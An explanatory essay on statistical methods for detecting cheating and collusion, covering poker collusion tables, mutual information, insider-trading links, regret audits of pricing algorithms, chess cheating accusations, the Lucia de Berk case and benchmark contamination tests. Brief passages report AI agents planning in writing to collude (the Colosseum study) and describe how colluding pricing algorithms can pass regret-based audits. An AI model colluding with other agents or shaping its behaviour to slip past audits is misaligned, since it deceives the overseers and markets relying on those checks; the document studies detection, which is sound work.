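Evidence that software acted does not prove that anyone broke a rule. A person may be entitled to send an agent to book a ticket on a website, while a company may use the same agent to copy pages that the site's owner has asked it to leave alone, and both would send the same kinds of clicks. Choudhary and colleagues mention a system from the internet company Cloudflare that lets agents identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so that a site can decide how to treat each one. A legitimate user's agent may lack a signature because the product does not support the system.

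Poker has clearer rules. The AGCO, which regulates gambling in Ontario, requires sites to warn players that using prohibited software against other people counts as cheating. According to TechRadar, poker sites ban programs that play for the user but have generally allowed other tools, such as those that estimate an opponent's likely cards. A person who follows such a tool closely may make decisions as regular as a bot's without breaking the rules. Someone who consults a forbidden program and clicks the buttons by hand is cheating, even though a human is moving the mouse.

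## How is hidden coordination between agents found?

Accounts that play alike may be copies of one program, or they may belong to different people who secretly help each other. Such collusion can be explicit, with secret meetings or messages, or tacit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes tacit collusion as informal cooperation between firms that watch and match each other's moves without communicating directly.

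Honest agents often act alike too. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, the owners may have phoned each other, or both may have paid more for their last delivery. Two copies of one AI model may make the same choice without communicating at all. If agents A and B act independently, then

P(A's action and B's action | common causes) = P(A's action | common causes) × P(B's action | common causes)

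where the common causes are the facts that honestly influence both. An investigator who doesn't know about the delivery costs will find that the two prices depend on each other, and may wrongly blame the owners.

### Who gains from each action

An investigator can check who benefits from agents' actions instead of looking for similar behaviour. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) does this with a collusion table, which records how much each player's actions help or harm every player.

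To fill in the table, the analyst needs an estimate, at each point in a hand, of how much each player will win or lose on average. Mazrooei and colleagues get this by assuming that everyone will play a fixed standard strategy for the rest of the hand. Here is an invented poker hand in which C has the best cards and A and B are partners:

| Point in the hand | A's expected result | B's expected result | C's expected result |
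|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| After the deal | −$3 | −$1 | +$4 |
| After A raises with a weak hand | −$5 | +$1 | +$4 |
| After B raises again | −$4 | +$6 | −$2 |
| After C and A fold | −$4 | +$6 | −$2 |

B's raise costs C $6, because the standard strategy would fold C's hand against two raises. The folds themselves change nothing, since the estimates already allowed for them. The collusion table assigns each change to whoever caused it, and puts the luck of the deal in its own column:

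| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | Cards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +1 | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| B | +2 | +5 | 0 | −1 | +6 |
| C | 0 | −6 | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores for each pair of players. The total impact score adds up the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B it is −2 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 6, compared with −2 for A and C and −1 for B and C. The marginal impact score measures how much better the two treat each other than they treat everyone else. For A and B it is (2 − 0) + (1 − (−6)) = 9.

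An honest B with a strong hand might have made the same raise, so the analyst has to average the scores over many hands. Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they tested the method on programs playing a simplified three-player hold'em. The colluding programs valued each dollar their partner won at 90 cents. Against an honest program, this gave them an average advantage of 5.3 big blinds per 100 hands.

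The 14 programs included a strong pair of colluders, a weak pair, and some "accidental colluders", which always helped whoever sat on one particular side of them. Every possible group of three played a million hands.

Of the 91 pairs, the strong colluders had the highest total impact score, at 10.1 big blinds per 100 hands, and the weak colluders came second with 3.9. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a list of the biggest winners would have missed them. But a pair of accidental colluders came third with 3.8, and a pair of accidental colluders had the highest marginal impact score. The method can therefore find players who help each other but can't show whether they intend to, and Mazrooei and colleagues present it as a screen.

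The method also needs a lot of data. Both pairs of colluders still ranked in the top four when each group of three played only 100,000 hands, but each pair belonged to 12 such groups and so played 1.2 million hands together. Mazrooei and colleagues cite a study in which professionals often played over 400,000 hands a year. At that rate, two partners who always played together would need about three years to play 1.2 million hands.

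The scores would be useless in bridge, because partners are supposed to help each other. *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, 2012) distinguishes players who coordinate permitted actions, such as re-raising a partner's bet, from players who cheat by telling each other their cards. Bridge forbids only the sharing of cards. Jeff Yan proposed in 2010 that AI researchers work on detecting it in online games. One could adapt the poker test for hidden cards by checking whether a player's choices depend on cards in the partner's hand that the bidding did not reveal. For example, an honest player who has to guess which suit to lead is unlikely to keep choosing the one in which the partner holds the ace.

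### Moves that go together

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, use mutual information, which measures how much easier it is to predict one agent's action if you know the other's. It is

mutual information = Σ P(a, b) × log₂[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where the sum covers every combination of an action a by one agent and an action b by the other. The unit is the bit, and the result is zero if the actions are independent.

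Suppose A wants B to win a rock-paper-scissors tournament. In half of their rounds, they follow a secret schedule in which A's move always loses to B's. In the other half, both play at random. The table shows how often each combination of moves occurs.

| | B plays rock | B plays paper | B plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays rock | 5.6% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| A plays paper | 5.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% |
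| A plays scissors | 22.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Each player still uses each move a third of the time, so neither player's moves look odd on their own. If the two were independent, every combination would occur 11.1% of the time. Three combinations are twice as common as that and six are half as common, so the mutual information is

2/3 × log₂(2) + 1/3 × log₂(1/2) = 1/3 bit

Luck also produces some mutual information in a short record. Over 100 rounds, the mutual information between honest players' moves would exceed about 0.07 bits 5% of the time, so the investigator would easily notice this pair. But if the pair used the schedule a fifth as often, in only one round in ten, their mutual information would be more than 20 times smaller, at 0.014 bits, and the investigator would need about 600 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting it.

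Bonjour and colleagues report that the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that it was also effective in poker.

Honest players' moves can still have high mutual information if they respond to a common cause. Suppose that a third player, C, plays only rock for half a match and then only scissors. Two honest opponents who notice will both play paper and then switch to rock. The mutual information between their moves is 1 bit, three times as much as between the colluders' moves. The investigator can correct for this by calculating the mutual information separately for each half, which gives zero. The correction is harder in poker, where players honestly respond to each other's bets and few situations recur exactly.

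Sometimes an innocent explanation fits the results as well as collusion does. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses tournaments in which programs repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. Some programs seemed to sacrifice themselves for particular rivals. But those rivals had a routine for restoring cooperation after a mistake, and the routine may have triggered a weakness in the programs that seemed to be helping them. The paper concludes that collusion is "essentially undetectable" when the behaviour that triggers it is also reasonable for a program playing to win.

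### Insiders who trade in the same weeks

Neupane and colleagues trained their classifier on the reports that directors, officers and large shareholders file about trades in their own company's stock. In *Needles in a haystack*, Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte (2025) searched the same kind of reports for colleagues who repeatedly traded at the same time. Their data covered about 71,000 people at 9,400 companies from 2014 to 2024.

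Jaeger and colleagues compared each insider's trades with the nearest trades in the same direction by each of that insider's colleagues. Two trades on the same day score 1, trades a day apart score 6/7, and the score falls to zero at a week. Suppose two insiders each made ten sales. Eight pairs were on the same day, one pair was a day apart, and each insider's remaining sale had no counterpart. Their similarity is (8 + 6/7 + 0) / 10 ≈ 0.89. The researchers linked two insiders if their similarity was above 0.8, each had at least eight trades, and their trades overlapped in at least four different weeks.

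Honest colleagues often trade in the same weeks because companies let insiders trade only during certain windows. People with short tenures have even fewer days to choose from. Suppose trading is permitted on 120 days a year, and two insiders each make eight trades in total on random permitted days. The chance that a given trade falls within a week of one of the colleague's is about 9% if both stay for ten years, and about 63% if both stay for only one.

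Jaeger and colleagues therefore built a null model that keeps each insider's number of trades and the period between the first and last, but moves the trades to random days within the first 30 business days of each quarter, when insiders can typically trade. A stricter model keeps the real dates of all trades at a company but shuffles the traders' names within each quarter. This preserves any burst of trading that followed public news. They simulated each model 1,000 times.

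| | Insiders with a link | Links | Links with similarity above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 4,650 | 7,007 | 3,472 |
| Random days within windows and tenures | 22 | 19 | 8 |
| Shuffled names | 780 | 1,450 | 340 |

Trading windows and tenure explain almost none of the links, and company-wide bursts of trading explain about a fifth. Most of the linked groups are pairs, and 93% of the groups involve only one company.

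The remaining links may have innocent explanations. Many companies award shares to all their directors on the same day each year, and executives often sell some shares automatically to pay tax on an award. Such transactions would match almost perfectly year after year. Shuffling names would break up many of these matches if other insiders traded in the same quarter, so the comparison would count the matches as coordination. Jaeger and colleagues removed institutional investors from the data, but they don't mention removing share awards. They argue that awards cannot explain the links of two especially well-connected insiders, because each was linked to only some fellow directors and the strength of the links varied. That argument is reasonable for those two insiders, but it doesn't cover the thousands of other links.

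One group of 41 insiders included 36 members of one family. The relatives may have shared secrets, or an adviser may have sold shares for all of them on the same day. The largest group stayed almost the same after every shuffle, which Jaeger and colleagues interpret as a sign that all its members were coordinating. But swapping names among people who trade on the same dates changes nothing, so the shuffle can't be used to distinguish coordination from a common cause.

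The evidence that the method finds real wrongdoing is also weak. Jaeger and colleagues write that the executive with the most unusual pattern of links had been prosecuted for insider trading, but the case they describe is a civil class action by shareholders. Three other highly ranked insiders were directors of a company whose executives faced fraud charges, though the directors did not. Judging these matches would require knowing how many lawsuits a search for 100 randomly chosen insiders would find. Jaeger and colleagues recommend their method only for choosing whom to investigate, and suggest adding data on whether the trades were unusually profitable.

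### The profit a seller gives up

Prices often move together in an honest market, because competitors watch each other and face the same customers. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore propose auditing pricing algorithms one seller at a time. The auditor checks whether each seller charged the price that was best for itself, given what its rivals charged. If several hotels charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, that does not count against them.

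The measure, calibrated regret, is the profit a seller gave up by not replacing each price it used with the best alternative. A competing seller should have little, because it would have noticed the better price and switched. Colluding sellers have more, because each could make more money by undercutting the others.

Suppose each item costs a seller $4, and the seller can charge $8 or $10. It charged $10 in 60% of rounds and $8 in the rest. An auditor knows how many items the seller would have sold at each price.

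| | Rounds in which it charged $10 | Rounds in which it charged $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales per round at $10 | 50 | 30 |
| Sales per round at $8 | 90 | 60 |
| Profit per round at $10 | $300 | $180 |
| Profit per round at $8 | $360 | $240 |
| Profit given up | $60 | $0 |

The calibrated regret is 0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $0 = $36 per round, or 13% of the seller's average profit of $276. The seller kept charging $10 when $8 would have earned more, which could indicate collusion or just bad pricing.

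A weaker measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with the profit from charging the best single price in every round. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass a test based on external regret. The seller offers a low price to customers it knows can't pay much, and matches a rival's inflated price for everyone else. No single price would earn more, so the external regret is zero or less. But the seller could earn more by replacing only the inflated price with a slightly lower one, so the calibrated regret is positive. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms with low external regret settled on competitive prices in simulations, but proves that low external regret is also compatible with very high collusive prices.

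A real auditor doesn't know what the seller would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues solve this by having the algorithm occasionally try each price at random and record the probability of choosing it. If it tries a price 1% of the time, the auditor gives each of those sales a weight of 100. Such large weights make the estimates very noisy. With ten possible prices, each tried at least 1% of the time, and a regret target of 1% of the highest price, their formula guarantees 95% reliability only after about 170 billion rounds. The formula is conservative, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the audit would suit a busy online market much better than a furniture shop with few sales.

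Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the requirement that the seller try every price. For each untried price, the auditor makes the assumption that fits the data and is worst for the seller. Since customers shouldn't buy more when the price rises, sales at an untried price of $9 can be at most what they were at $8. The seller passes if its regret is low even under this assumption.

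### Unknown costs

The auditor also has to know the seller's costs, or at least a plausible range. In the two-price example, the regret would be zero if the cost were between $5.50 and $6 instead of $4, because a seller with higher costs has less reason to cut its price. So an auditor who considers $6 plausible would have to pass the seller.

The 2025 study found the same problem in simulations. Two sellers used Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method, for a million rounds. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but fell to about 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, for example, the seller would fail if the auditor knew the true cost but pass if the auditor thought 0.3 was possible.

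The sellers' algorithms used the true costs and still arrived at prices that would have suited a seller with higher costs, so the sellers had not lied. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of plausible costs. Suppliers of pricing software could also have it record the costs that sellers enter.

### Coordination that leaves regret low

Even an auditor who knows the costs may miss bidders who coordinate only how their bids vary. Suppose five bidders' offers vary around $100 with a standard deviation of $5, and the highest bidder pays what they bid. If the bids are independent and follow a normal curve, the highest bid averages about $105.80. If the five secretly arrange for their bids to rise and fall together, the highest bid averages only $100, although each bidder's bids, viewed separately, look the same as before.

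*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) estimates from real data that a five-member coalition of this kind could take between 4.6% and 10.6% of sellers' revenue, depending on how one measures the normal variation in bids. Honest bidders in a noisy market already have some regret, and coordination doesn't raise it, so an audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders would also pass the coalition. This assumes that the variation in honest bids is mostly noise, which the data make plausible but don't prove. A test of mutual information could detect that the members' bids move together, but the investigator would again have to rule out that all five were responding to the same news.

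A more basic objection is that antitrust law does not define competition as low regret. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and tacit collusion is not illegal in itself. Courts have been reluctant to punish it partly because it is hard to distinguish from independent decisions that take rivals' likely reactions into account. Hartline and colleagues propose their audit as a new rule for algorithms, not as a way to prove an agreement under existing law.

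The rule would sometimes be stricter than the law. Suppose a seller keeps charging $10 because it expects its rival to match any price cut. It may fail the audit without having agreed to anything, because calibrated regret treats the rival's prices as fixed. A seller with a badly designed algorithm could fail too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes it as useful that the audit identifies both bad algorithms and those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies a rival's last move. Hartline and colleagues also think it fair to fail bad algorithms, since good ones are readily available.

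In other cases the audit would pass conduct that is plainly illegal. If two firms agree that one will sell only in the north and the other only in the south, neither has a rival in its own territory. Each maximises its profit by charging a monopoly price, so its regret is zero. But American law prohibits dividing up a market like this, whatever the effect on prices.

Investigators usually need evidence of communication to prove an agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the rental software company RealPage, alleging that landlords had used its software to share confidential information and align their rents. A record of rents alone could not have shown that landlords used the software this way.

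Messages are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Colosseum* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, found that some agents planned in writing to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions. Human competitors who agreed to fix prices but did not do so might pass a regret audit, although the agreement itself would be illegal.

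## How often do these tests accuse the innocent?

Every test described so far flags some honest agents, and investigators often run such tests on thousands of people. The probability that a flagged agent is dishonest depends on the base rate, which is the share of dishonest agents among those tested.

In chess, an honest player's agreement with an engine gives a z-score of 4 or more in about one performance in 31,574. Suppose officials screen 100,000 performances, 10 of which involve cheating, and the test catches half the cheats. It will flag 5 cheats and about 3.2 honest players, so the probability that a flagged player cheated is

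5 / (5 + 3.2) ≈ 61%

With more or fewer cheats, the result changes a great deal:

| Cheats among 100,000 | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 61% |
| 100 | 50 | 3.2 | 94% |

An official who reads "1 in 31,574" as the probability that the player is innocent commits the prosecutor's fallacy. In the middle row, the probability of innocence is 39%, about 12,000 times as high.

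Regan (2013), in *Littlewood's Law*, interprets the odds as an estimate of how often officials who punish everyone above a given score will punish someone honest. The title refers to the mathematician John Littlewood, who argued that people witness a million-to-one event about once a month because they notice so many things. Rare scores turn up in chess for the same reason. A weekly collection of tournament games contained about 1,000 performances at the time, so a typical week included a 1-in-1,000 score. An honest professional who has played 150 tournaments has a 78% chance of at least one score that looks like a 1-in-100 event.

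These figures also assume that the null model correctly predicts how often honest players get extreme scores. Without the correction for dependence between moves, for example, a reported score of 4 may really be 3.5. The test would then flag about 23 honest players instead of three, and the share of flagged players who cheated would fall from 61% to 18%.

### Nakamura's 46 games

In November 2023, Hikaru Nakamura played 46 games of blitz, a fast form of chess, on Chess.com, winning 45 and drawing one. Vladimir Kramnik publicly raised suspicions that Nakamura had cheated. Chess.com's chief executive later asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, to examine the streak, and gave him the complete results of seven top players. The company did not pay Rosenthal.

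Rosenthal (2024), in *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, started with the probability of each result in a single game. If White's rating is D points higher than Black's, then

White's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + 14) / 390))

probability of a draw = (1/8) × e^(−(D / 400)²)

The number 14 accounts for the advantage of moving first. A draw counts as half a point, so the probability of a win is the expected score minus half the probability of a draw. Rosenthal chose the constants to fit about 293,000 games.

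Nakamura was a heavy favourite in the 46 games, with an expected score of 40. If all his opponents had been equally strong, he would have had about an 83.5% chance of winning each game and a 6.9% chance of drawing it. The probability of winning all 46, or winning 45 and drawing one, would be

0.835^46 + 46 × 0.069 × 0.835^45 ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 830. Rosenthal got the same figure from the opponents' actual ratings.

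That would be fairly strong evidence against luck if Kramnik had chosen those 46 games before Nakamura played them. But people noticed the games because of the streak, and Nakamura had played 57,421 games on the site in ten years. Those games divide into about 1,248 separate stretches of 46. If each stretch had a 1 in 830 chance of going this well, there would be a 78% chance of at least one such streak.

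Some stretches of games are harder than others, and a streak can begin at any game, so Rosenthal also simulated the whole record 100 times using the real ratings. He counted streaks of at least 30 games with no losses, at most one draw and a probability below 1 in 500. Nakamura had 10, and the simulated players averaged 9.25. Nakamura's least likely streak was a different one, 41 games in March 2020 with a probability of about 1 in 11,600. In 43 of the 100 simulations, the simulated honest player had an even less likely streak.

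A long streak against much weaker opponents need not be unlikely. Nakamura once went 121 games with no losses and at most one draw, but his opponents' average rating was about 1,600 and his own was over 3,000. He had about a 1 in 9 chance of doing that well.

Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had combined games played at different speeds. Rosenthal repeated the analysis for three-minute games only, and 29% of the simulations contained a streak less likely than any of Nakamura's. He also checked for a "hot hand", a tendency for good results to come in clusters, and found almost no relation between one game and the next.

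The analysis removes the reason for suspicion, but it could hardly have detected cheating in those 46 games. Judging by the median simulation, a streak would need a probability below roughly 1 in 140,000 to be surprising in such a long record. Even winning all 46 games would not have met that threshold, since the probability of doing so was about 1 in 4,000. Rosenthal also points out that someone who cheats consistently may have the same record as a stronger honest player.

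In a 2023 preprint cited by Rosenthal, *Kramnik vs Nakamura or Bayes vs p-value*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov applied a Bayesian analysis to the streak. They based their prior on Viswanathan Anand's assessment of how rare cheating is among top players, and concluded that Nakamura had a 99.6% chance of being innocent. They accused Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy, but they also rejected Nakamura's defence that Kramnik had cherry-picked the games, because they think the strength of evidence does not depend on why somebody looked at it.

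Selection still matters in such an analysis because it affects which prior is appropriate. Suppose there was a 1% chance that Nakamura had cheated in exactly one of the 1,248 stretches. The chance that he cheated in this one was then about 1 in 125,000. The streak is at most 830 times as probable from a cheat as from an honest player, so the odds after seeing it are still at least 150 to 1 against cheating in those games. Multiplying the odds for the whole career by 830 would wrongly give about 8 to 1 in favour of cheating.

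### The decision against Kramnik

Kramnik published statistics about many other players on social media. In July 2026 a three-member panel of FIDE's ethics commission ruled on posts from September 2023 to October 2025. According to FIDE's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026), one post listed twelve top players under the heading "2024 all Cheating Tuesdays", a play on Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly tournament. Others gave players' statistics and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

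The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular streamer, denied cheating and said the allegations had taken a toll on him. He died in October 2025, aged 29. ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026) reports that the cause was an abnormal heartbeat after an accidental overdose. FIDE's Fair Play Commission mentioned his death as context but did not claim that the accusations caused it. Kramnik said there was no evidence linking the two.

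The Fair Play Commission had consulted Regan, David Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas, who all agreed that Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal human play. Smerdon applied Kramnik's own parameters to Chess.com's top 50 blitz players and found only ordinary variation. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or Naroditsky.

Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood his method, which looks for "overperforming" streaks, not winning streaks. The panel gave him the benefit of the doubt. He had not fully disclosed the method, so the experts could not definitively show that it was unreliable. He also argued that his posts were requests for an investigation, not accusations, and that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored them.

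The panel unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing to be a role model. A majority also found him guilty of six other charges, including reckless accusations of cheating. The majority held that someone who keeps linking named players to suspicious results is accusing them, even without saying that they cheated. A statistical analysis might justify a private inquiry, but not a public accusation.

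The panel's chairperson, Khaled Arfa, disagreed about the reckless accusations. He argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion because other leading players had publicly expressed similar doubts. The panel cleared Kramnik of three charges, including causing reputational harm.

The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of €25,000. The panel imposed a two-year ban but suspended the second year, so Kramnik will serve that year only if he breaks the rules again within a three-year probation period. He must also do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community.

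Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The court scheduled a hearing for December 4, 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (2026), a Russian news report. He has also said he is suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000.

### Lucia de Berk

Similar statistical mistakes helped send an innocent woman to prison. In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life for murdering patients. Colleagues had become suspicious after a baby died during one of her shifts, and hospital managers searched for other deaths and emergencies when she had been present. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court, calculated that the probability of a nurse being present at so many incidents by chance was 1 in 342 million.

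The data came from three wards in two hospitals:

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | Incidents in her shifts | Probability of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the first probability by 27, the number of nurses on that ward, because any of them might have had such a record. This made it about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied the probabilities for the three wards together.

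Multiplying the p-values from each ward unfairly penalises nurses who change wards. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of one half on each of 20 wards would get a combined figure of about 1 in a million. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, corrects for the number of wards. In the actual case, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million.

That is still tiny, but it assumes that every nurse is equally likely to experience an incident on any given shift. In reality, some nurses care for sicker patients, work at more dangerous times or call a doctor sooner. The statisticians Richard Gill, Piet Groeneboom and Peter de Jong therefore used a model in which nurses' incident rates vary. If one pools the three wards, a nurse with de Berk's number of shifts would average 3.1 incidents, and she had 14. The probability of at least 14 depends heavily on how much the rates vary:

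| Standard deviation of nurses' incident rates | Probability of 14 or more incidents |
|---|---|
| Zero (all nurses alike) | 1 in 180,000 |
| Half the average rate | 1 in 720 |
| Equal to the average rate | 1 in 49 |

The last row uses Gill and colleagues' assumption. With corrected data, they put the probability at about 1 in 25. That may be too high, because nobody had measured how much nurses' rates vary. But even a probability of 1 in 720 would mean that about 14 of every 10,000 nurses have a record like hers, and nurses who murder patients are presumably much rarer.

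The incident count was also unreliable, because hospital staff already suspected de Berk when they decided which events were suspicious. The children's ward had seven deaths in the three years before she arrived and six in the three years she worked there, which is hard to reconcile with a series of murders.

An appeal court upheld de Berk's life sentence in 2004 and said it relied on medical evidence instead of the calculation. But the apparent pattern had already influenced which deaths people considered unnatural. Medical experts later concluded that the baby whose death started the case could have died naturally, and a court acquitted her in April 2010.

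### Ways to accuse fewer innocent people

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose again that 10 of 100,000 chess performances involve cheating, and that the cheats' z-scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Cheats flagged, out of 10 | Honest players flagged | Share of flagged players who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4 | 135 | 6% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 61% |
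| 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 90% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.03 | 98% |

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold for each test by dividing the acceptable risk of any false positive by the number of tests. To keep the risk of flagging even one honest player among 100,000 below 5%, officials would have to flag only players with a p-value below 1 in 2 million, or a z-score above about 4.9. At that threshold, they would catch about two of the ten cheats.

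False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the share of flags that are false, instead of the risk that there will be any. In the usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst ranks all the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit:

limit = rank × acceptable share of false flags / number of tests

The analyst then finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, and flags that player and everyone ranked above. Here are the four smallest p-values from an invented group of 1,000 players, with an acceptable share of 10%:

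| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.0002 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00028 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | No |

If every p-value after the third exceeds its limit, the procedure flags the first three players. It includes the second player, whose p-value is above its limit, because the third player's p-value is within its limit. A Bonferroni correction that allows a 10% risk of any false flag would flag only the first player.

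This procedure adapts to the amount of cheating without anyone estimating it. With 10 cheats among the 100,000 performances, it would set the threshold at a z-score of around 4.5. With 100 cheats, the threshold would fall to about 3.8. However, the 10% is an average over all the flags, and a player who barely crosses the threshold is more likely to be innocent than the one with the highest score. The procedure also needs accurate p-values, so it would not have helped de Berk.

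Fresh data can remove far more false positives while missing far fewer cheats. Suppose officials flag everyone who scores at least 3, then judge each flagged player only on their next performance, using the same threshold. Of the 135 honest players flagged, only about 0.2 will reach the threshold again, while about 7 of the 10 cheats will if they keep cheating in the same way. A player flagged both times is therefore about 97% likely to be a cheat. That is nearly as high as with a single threshold of 5, and officials catch more than four times as many cheats.

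Kramnik could have been fair to Nakamura in the same way, by announcing a test after the streak and applying it only to later games. But a fresh sample corrects only for luck and selection. A teenager whose official rating is 200 points too low will outperform it again in the next tournament, and a nurse who cares for the sickest patients will again be present at more deaths. Investigators also need to check that the null model fits honest people in the same situation.

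### Investigation and punishment

The amount of evidence that officials need should depend on what they plan to do with it. A measure is worthwhile if

odds of guilt > harm to an innocent person / benefit if the person is guilty

If wrongly banning an honest player is 100 times as bad as failing to ban a cheat, a ban requires odds of at least 100 to 1 that the player is cheating. Searching an innocent player for a phone does little harm. If the benefit of searching a cheat is 20 times that harm, odds of 1 to 20 are enough. In the example above, the odds for a player who scores at least 3 are about 1 to 16, so officials could justify a search but not a ban.

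Regan suggests requiring 99.5% certainty, or one wrong decision in 200, for a finding of cheating, but adds that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences are. The FIDE panel made a similar distinction when it accepted that an analysis might justify a private inquiry. A public accusation resembles a punishment because it can damage a player's career before anyone has tested the evidence.

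The main argument against strict standards is that most cheats will escape. A threshold of 5 misses 84% of cheats whose scores average 4, and nearly all of those who cheat so carefully that their scores average only 2. The cheats' opponents lose games and prize money, and honest players may lose confidence in the results. Cheats can also adjust their play to a known threshold. One reader of *Littlewood’s Law* commented that if FIDE adopted a fixed limit of 4.5 standard deviations, cheats would find ways to stay below it.

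Careful cheats can score low, so a clean test may not prove innocence, but that is a poor reason to punish people on weaker evidence. If all ten cheats averaged a score of 2, a threshold of 3 would catch only one or two of them, and officials would punish about 85 honest players for every cheat they caught. Lowering the threshold therefore accuses many more innocent people while catching few careful cheats.

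Combining several tournaments catches more cheats. Over nine tournaments, a cheat who averages a score of 2 in each would average a combined score of 6, and would exceed a threshold of 5 about 84% of the time. If the model were perfect, honest players would still exceed it only once in 3.5 million tries, but in practice inaccurate ratings make such long records less reliable. For the most careful cheats, officials therefore have to rely mainly on physical evidence and on preventive measures that don't require accusing anybody, such as searching everyone for devices or delaying the broadcast of moves.

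## Can an AI model's results show that it had already seen the answers?

A language model learns from text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, the model becomes an informed agent, even if nobody meant to cheat, and its score partly measures memory. This is called contamination, and it mostly affects benchmarks, the published question sets that developers use to compare models. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour.

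*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes several ways for answers to reach a model. The training data may contain the questions, the documents used to write them, or later reports of an event the model is supposed to predict. For example, a private medical test based on published case reports can leak even if nobody has released its questions. The training data may also contain so many similar problems that the model can answer by following a template. Looking up answers while working is a separate problem, because it depends on the agent's particular run and not on the training.

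### The order of the questions

A benchmark is usually a file with the questions in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never saw the file should not find it more probable than any other order, whereas a model that memorised the file should. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this idea into a randomisation test. The investigator joins the questions into one long text, measures how probable the model finds it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. Then

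p-value = (1 + shuffles more probable than the published order) / (1 + all shuffles)

If the model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to any of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. Like shuffling the hidden cards in poker, this test requires no estimate of how well an honest agent should do. The investigator needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which some companies do not provide, but does not need the training data or the model's internal parameters.

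With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/100, however well the model has memorized the file. So Oren and colleagues also cut the file into 50 pieces, shuffled the questions within each piece, and tested whether the model gave the published order a higher probability, on average, than the shuffled orders. For one benchmark, this gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion. The simple test would need around 100 billion shuffles to reach that.

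Oren and colleagues measured the test's power by training a small model on Wikipedia and ten sets of benchmark questions. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. Missing a single copy may not matter much, because in research they cite, one copy hardly affected scores.

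They then tested 38 combinations of public models and benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Across 38 tests, there is about a 4% chance of getting at least one value that low by luck, so this is borderline evidence at best.

The test can wrongly flag a model that has never seen the questions if their published order is not arbitrary. For example, any model will assign a higher probability to questions numbered 1, 2, 3 when they appear in that order. Oren and colleagues checked for this with a model that could not have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on medical research papers. Benchmark authors could prevent the problem by shuffling their questions before publication and saying so.

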